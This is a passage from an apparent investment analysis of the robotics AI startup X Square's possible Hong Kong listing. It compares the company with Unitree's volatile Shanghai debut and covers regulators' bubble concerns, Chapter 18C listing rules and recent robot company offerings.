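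The article's best argument is about the cost of each new customer. X Square still adapts its model for every paid job. If it has to keep doing so, it is a contractor that uses AI, and investors pay much less for contractors than for companies that can sell the same software repeatedly.

凤凰网 also raises a concern about how the company's access to homes has changed. In March, customers paid 149 yuan for a visit from a cleaner and a robot. More recently, X Square has been offering families up to 3,000 yuan a month to let an operator bring in a robot and record data from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. The article concludes that robots in homes are still more of a nuisance than a service. That seems too strong, since the cleaning visits sold out and a company can reasonably pay for data it needs. But investors shouldn't count these homes as customers, because X Square is paying them.

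The case for X Square is that a manufacturer's current sales may be a poor guide to the much larger market investors hope for. Unitree's robots are famous for dancing and martial arts but have had little success in wider commercial use, according to The Straits Times' *China robot maker Unitree’s post-listing slump sparks bubble fears* (2026). If robots need a capable model to become useful workers, the model's developer could earn a large share of the profits, and might even license the model to other manufacturers. This could justify paying as much for X Square as for a company with sales, but only if its model is better than those the manufacturers can develop or buy.

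Bankers told 钛媒体 that X Square was the only company waiting to list in Hong Kong whose main selling point was an end-to-end robot model developed entirely in-house. The article describes X Square's model as trained from scratch, in contrast to rivals that repackage open models. That may be true of WALL-B, for which X Square has published no technical report. But the company's best-documented models, WALL-OSS-0.5 and WALL-WM, start from Alibaba's Qwen and Wan respectively, so the contrast doesn't hold for them.

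Comparisons with Figure need similar care. After X Square's parcel-sorting livestream in August, some reports said its rate of 1,816 parcels an hour was about 45% higher than Figure's 1,248. A Chinese video blogger pointed out that Figure's rate was an average over 200 hours, with several full-size humanoids taking turns, while X Square used fixed arms for one hour. X Square later completed a run of more than five hours, which partly addresses the difference in duration.

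One person in the industry told 凤凰网 that conditions in China could not support a full equivalent of Figure, and that startups there do better by perfecting one application first. X Square is targeting homes, warehouses, factories and elder care at once, with far less money than Figure.

### Unitree's first weeks on the market

Unitree was the first humanoid maker to list on a mainland Chinese exchange. Its shares began trading on 19 August 2026 on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. According to Outlook Business' *Unitree IPO Stokes Fear That China’s Humanoid Robot Boom Is A Bubble*, the company had originally aimed for a valuation of about 42 billion yuan. It raised about 6.1 billion yuan at a valuation of 61 billion, and the shares then went far higher:

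| Time | Share price (yuan) | Value of company (billion yuan) | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 150.80 | 61 | 36 |
| Highest price on 19 August | 1,100 | 445 | 262 |
| Close on 19 August | 845 | 342 | 201 |
| Close on 20 August | 687 | 278 | 163 |
| September | 513.93 | 208 | 122 |

Investors who received shares at the offer price had more than tripled their money by September, while those who bought at the first day's close had lost nearly 40%. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026) quotes market observers who called the early fall a normal adjustment after a very popular offering.

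Part of the jump came from how Shanghai listings work. The exchange guides the offer price, so bankers can't raise it much when demand is strong, and restrictions on short-selling make it hard to bet against an overpriced share. Over the past three years, new shares on China's markets have risen by an average of 226% on their first day, The Straits Times reports. Unitree's 460% gain was still about twice that. Dong Baozhen, who runs the asset manager Lingtong Shengtai, said either the offer price or the first-day price had to be wrong, and he blamed the first-day price.

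Unitree's growth was also slowing. Revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, but Global Times reported growth of 68% in the first quarter of 2026. Outlook Business reported that the company forecast growth of 36% to 45% for the first half, which implies about 20% to 34% in the second quarter. Adjusted net profit fell 53% in the first quarter, to 40 million yuan.

At its September price, Unitree was worth about ten times X Square's last valuation. The gap may not mean that X Square is undervalued at 20 billion yuan, because Unitree's Shanghai price reflects scarce shares and enthusiastic small investors. X Square has reportedly applied to list in Hong Kong, where large institutions have more influence on the offer price. The 61 billion yuan valuation at which Unitree itself sold shares is a more cautious benchmark, although price guidance may have kept it too low.

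### Warnings of a bubble

Officials began to worry well before Unitree's shares fell. In November 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots and that many of their products were alike. In January, 鄭's *機械人IPO活躍 小米有份、斯坦德來港遞表 宇樹澄清正常推上市* described a report that officials had stopped a fast-track listing for Unitree to cool the sector. Unitree denied the report and said it had never applied for the fast track. State funds also kept buying into robot companies, which signalled support for investment even if the government wanted less of it.

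Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, told Global Times that the real boom might come next year or in ten years. Pan reasoned that humanoids cost a lot and struggle to beat the machines that already do each job, such as industrial robots in factories and robot vacuums in homes. The argument applies less to X Square's parcel-sorting arms, which are not humanoids, but they also compete with ordinary automation.

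Gao Xingkun, a fund manager at China Southern Asset Management, thinks it is unfair to judge robot makers by profit alone. In The Straits Times, Gao compared them with China's electric-car makers, which also spent heavily before their industry took off. The comparison is reasonable for the industry as a whole, but many early electric-car makers failed, and an investor who is right about robots can still lose everything by choosing the wrong startup.

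Regulators were more concerned about the quality of the companies' sales. NDTV reported that after Unitree's fall, regulators used informal instructions, known as window guidance, to hold back some humanoid listings. One source said such listings had effectively stopped, while another described a slowdown without a formal ban. Gasgoo's *Robot "IPO Wave" Hits the Brakes* (2026) relays a report from *The Information* that applicants now have a better chance if they can show recurring revenue, shrinking losses or genuine innovation. Regulators had published no such rule by 11 September.

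These sales often involve centres where people operate robots to record training data. A robot company and a local government set up a joint venture, and the government supplies as much as 80% or 90% of the initial money. The venture can then order robots from the company, which records the orders as revenue. Private investors value the company more highly as a result, and the sales help it qualify for a listing. But the orders may stop once the centre is full.

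Suppose investors value a company at 40 times its revenue of 300 million yuan, or 12 billion yuan. If 200 million of that revenue came from data centres and investors ignore it, the same multiple gives a valuation of 4 billion, a fall of 67%. A person close to investors told Reuters that some robot companies could lose 60% to 70% of their value in this way.

In September, Shao Tianlan, chief executive of the robot company Mech-Mind, similarly alleged that some highly valued rivals relied on data centres and sales to related companies as they rushed to list. "The secondary market is not a venture capital market," Shao wrote, meaning that the public should not have to fund companies at such an early stage. Shao named no companies in the passages that Gasgoo and NDTV quote, and Mech-Mind competes with some of these firms for investors' money. But the regulators' questions suggest that the complaint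 had some basis.

None of the reports links X Square to this kind of revenue. Its valuation also depends mainly on hopes for its models, so removing some sales would do less direct damage. The regulators' new standard could be a bigger obstacle. X Square has never published its revenue or losses, so it can't yet show the public that it has revenue or that its losses are shrinking. It would have to rely heavily on the case for innovation.

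Prices in private deals have already started to fall, and Leo Wang told Reuters that some had dropped by 30% to 50%. A cut of that size would reduce X Square's valuation from 20 billion yuan to between 10 and 14 billion, but no one has reported one. X Square doesn't appear to have announced a new funding round or valuation since June, so its last known valuation predates Unitree's fall, the regulators' slowdown and a global technology sell-off in October.

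### X Square's reported application

According to 凤凰网, the *South China Morning Post* reported the confidential application on 5 August, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. 钛媒体 published its own exclusive report on 6 August. The sources are anonymous, but the reports agree, and X Square had not commented by mid-August.

In September, Reuters named X Square among at least half a dozen companies preparing to go public. X Square, AgiBot and Deep Robotics did not reply when Reuters asked whether regulators had slowed their plans. No later information about X Square's application is public, so it is unclear whether the company is moving ahead, waiting or has given up for now.

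A Hong Kong listing usually goes through these steps:

1. The company hires sponsors, which are investment banks that check its business and take responsibility for the application. AgiBot chose Citic, CICC and Morgan Stanley.
2. The sponsors send the exchange an application with a draft prospectus. A company from mainland China must also file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC).
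3. The exchange and Hong Kong's securities regulator ask questions, and the company revises the draft. The CSRC carries out its own review.
4. The exchange's listing committee holds a hearing and decides whether the company may proceed.
5. The company publishes a nearly final prospectus, asks large investors how much they would buy and at what price, and opens a smaller offer to the public.
6. The company and its banks set the final price, and trading begins.

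The last steps before a listing can go quickly. Mech-Mind had completed its CSRC filing by 12 August and began trading on 1 September. Because the CSRC is also involved in Hong Kong listings, a company can't avoid the mainland slowdown simply by listing there.

Most applicants have traditionally had to publish the draft prospectus when they apply. Since May 2025, the exchange has let specialist technology and biotechnology companies keep it private during the review. Competitors and investors can't see the accounts, main customers or risks in that time, and the public may never see them if the application fails. The company must publish the document after it passes the hearing. An application lapses after six months, but the company can renew it.

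Companies can wait a long time for the CSRC. Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company, applied confidentially in January and was still waiting in November, according to The Standard's *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin may defer HK IPO in 2027* (2026). Baidu denied rumours of a delay but said it could not discuss progress during a confidential filing. X Square's silence since August is therefore normal, and outsiders can infer very little from it.

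A published prospectus would help readers resolve many of the open questions about the June valuation. Hong Kong prospectuses normally include revenue and losses, as well as what earlier investors paid, when they paid and what special rights they received. Readers could then work out how much the last three rounds raised and whether investors had redemption clauses.

### Rules for companies with little revenue

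Hong Kong opened a route for technology companies with little or no revenue in March 2023, under Chapter 18C of its listing rules. Robotics is among the industries it covers. The exchange calls a company "commercial" if its technology products brought in at least HK$250 million (about 215 million yuan) in its latest financial year, and "pre-commercial" if they brought in less. In September 2024 it lowered the minimum valuations for three years:

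| Requirement | Commercial | Pre-commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the latest year | At least HK$250 million | Less than HK$250 million |
| Minimum value at listing until August 2027 | HK$4 billion | HK$8 billion |
| Original minimum value | HK$6 billion | HK$10 billion |
| Share of operating spending on research | At least 15% | At least 30% or 50%, depending on revenue |

X Square's valuation of 20 billion yuan (about HK$23 billion) could fall by almost two thirds and still meet the lower pre-commercial minimum, so size is unlikely to be a problem. A pre-commercial company must also explain how it expects to reach HK$250 million in revenue and have enough money to cover at least 125% of its costs over the next year. X Square would therefore have to set out a sales plan, which it has not done publicly.

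The exchange also requires experienced outside investors to have put substantial money into a company well before it applies to list, as evidence that the business is credible. X Square should have little trouble meeting this requirement because its backers are well known.

Chapter 18C normally requires three financial years of operation and research before a company can list. X Square started in December 2023, so its third full calendar year ends in December 2026. A listing is therefore more likely in 2027 than in 2026, unless the exchange counts the few weeks of 2023 as a financial year or makes an exception.

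Companies can apply to list in Hong Kong while losing money. Standard Robots, which makes mobile robots for factories and has Xiaomi as a shareholder, applied with revenue of 190 million yuan and a loss of 160 million for the first nine months of 2025, according to 鄭. Excelland Robotics, which makes delivery and cleaning robots, used Chapter 18C. The Standard's *Excelland Robotics kicks off Hong Kong IPO* reported that it lost 31 million yuan on revenue of 76.5 million in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue had grown by 5% and the loss by 20%, yet the company hoped to raise up to HK$880 million.

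Excelland initially set aside only 5% of its offering for the Hong Kong public. Under Chapter 18C, that portion rises to 10% if public demand reaches ten times the supply and to 20% at 50 times. Institutions still receive at least 80%, so a startup can't rely on small investors to buy most of the shares it offers.

### What Hong Kong investors have paid

New listings across the Hong Kong market had raised HK$388 billion by early November 2026, close to the full-year record of HK$427 billion set in 2010. Robot companies kept applying to list even after mainland regulators became stricter. In October, The Standard's *CATL-backed Noetix Robotics files confidentially for HK IPO, Bloomberg reports* said that Noetix, which makes humanoid robots, might list as early as 2027. AI² Robotics was also considering a share sale that year.

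By 21 September, Mech-Mind's shares had fallen nearly 20% from their first-day high, compared with 55% for Unitree. The smaller fall suggests less speculation in Hong Kong, but a drop from a first-day high is a poor measure of what investors think a company is worth. Investors who bought at the offer price may still have made money.

Changzhou Microintelligence, which makes AI-guided industrial robots, is more useful evidence because it tried to sell the same number of shares twice. Its revenue grew from 434 million yuan in 2023 to 796 million in 2025. In October, it offered 37.3 million shares at up to HK$21.46 each, but withdrew the offer during a sell-off in technology shares, as investors around the world questioned whether spending on AI would pay off.

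Changzhou Microintelligence revived its Hong Kong IPO in November with a price range of HK$12.07 to HK$15.69. The Standard's *Changzhou Microintelligence seeks up to $584.9m in revived Hong Kong IPO* reported that the company could go as low as HK$10.87 if the market worsened. The final price was HK$12.07, the bottom of the main range and 44% below October's maximum. The October offer might also have sold for less than its maximum, so the true fall was probably smaller.

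Trading began on 4 December, and the shares rose as high as HK$23.10 on the first day, above the October maximum. Changzhou Microintelligence (2026) called the response enthusiastic, though demand was much stronger among the public than among institutions. Members of the public applied for more than 2,500 times the 10% of the offering set aside for them, while institutions applied for only 1.32 times their 90%.

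The low offer price is consistent with weak demand from institutions, and the first-day jump with a shortage of shares for everyone else. Investors had traded only about 7.3 million shares by the time of the company's announcement. Anyone who sold that day gained from the rise, but it doesn't show that large investors would have paid HK$23 for the whole offering.

X Square would need much more from those institutions than Changzhou Microintelligence, which raised HK$450 million with annual sales of 796 million yuan and more than 25 large companies among its customers. If X Square sold 10% of its shares, the same proportion as Unitree, at its June valuation, it would have to raise about HK$2.3 billion.
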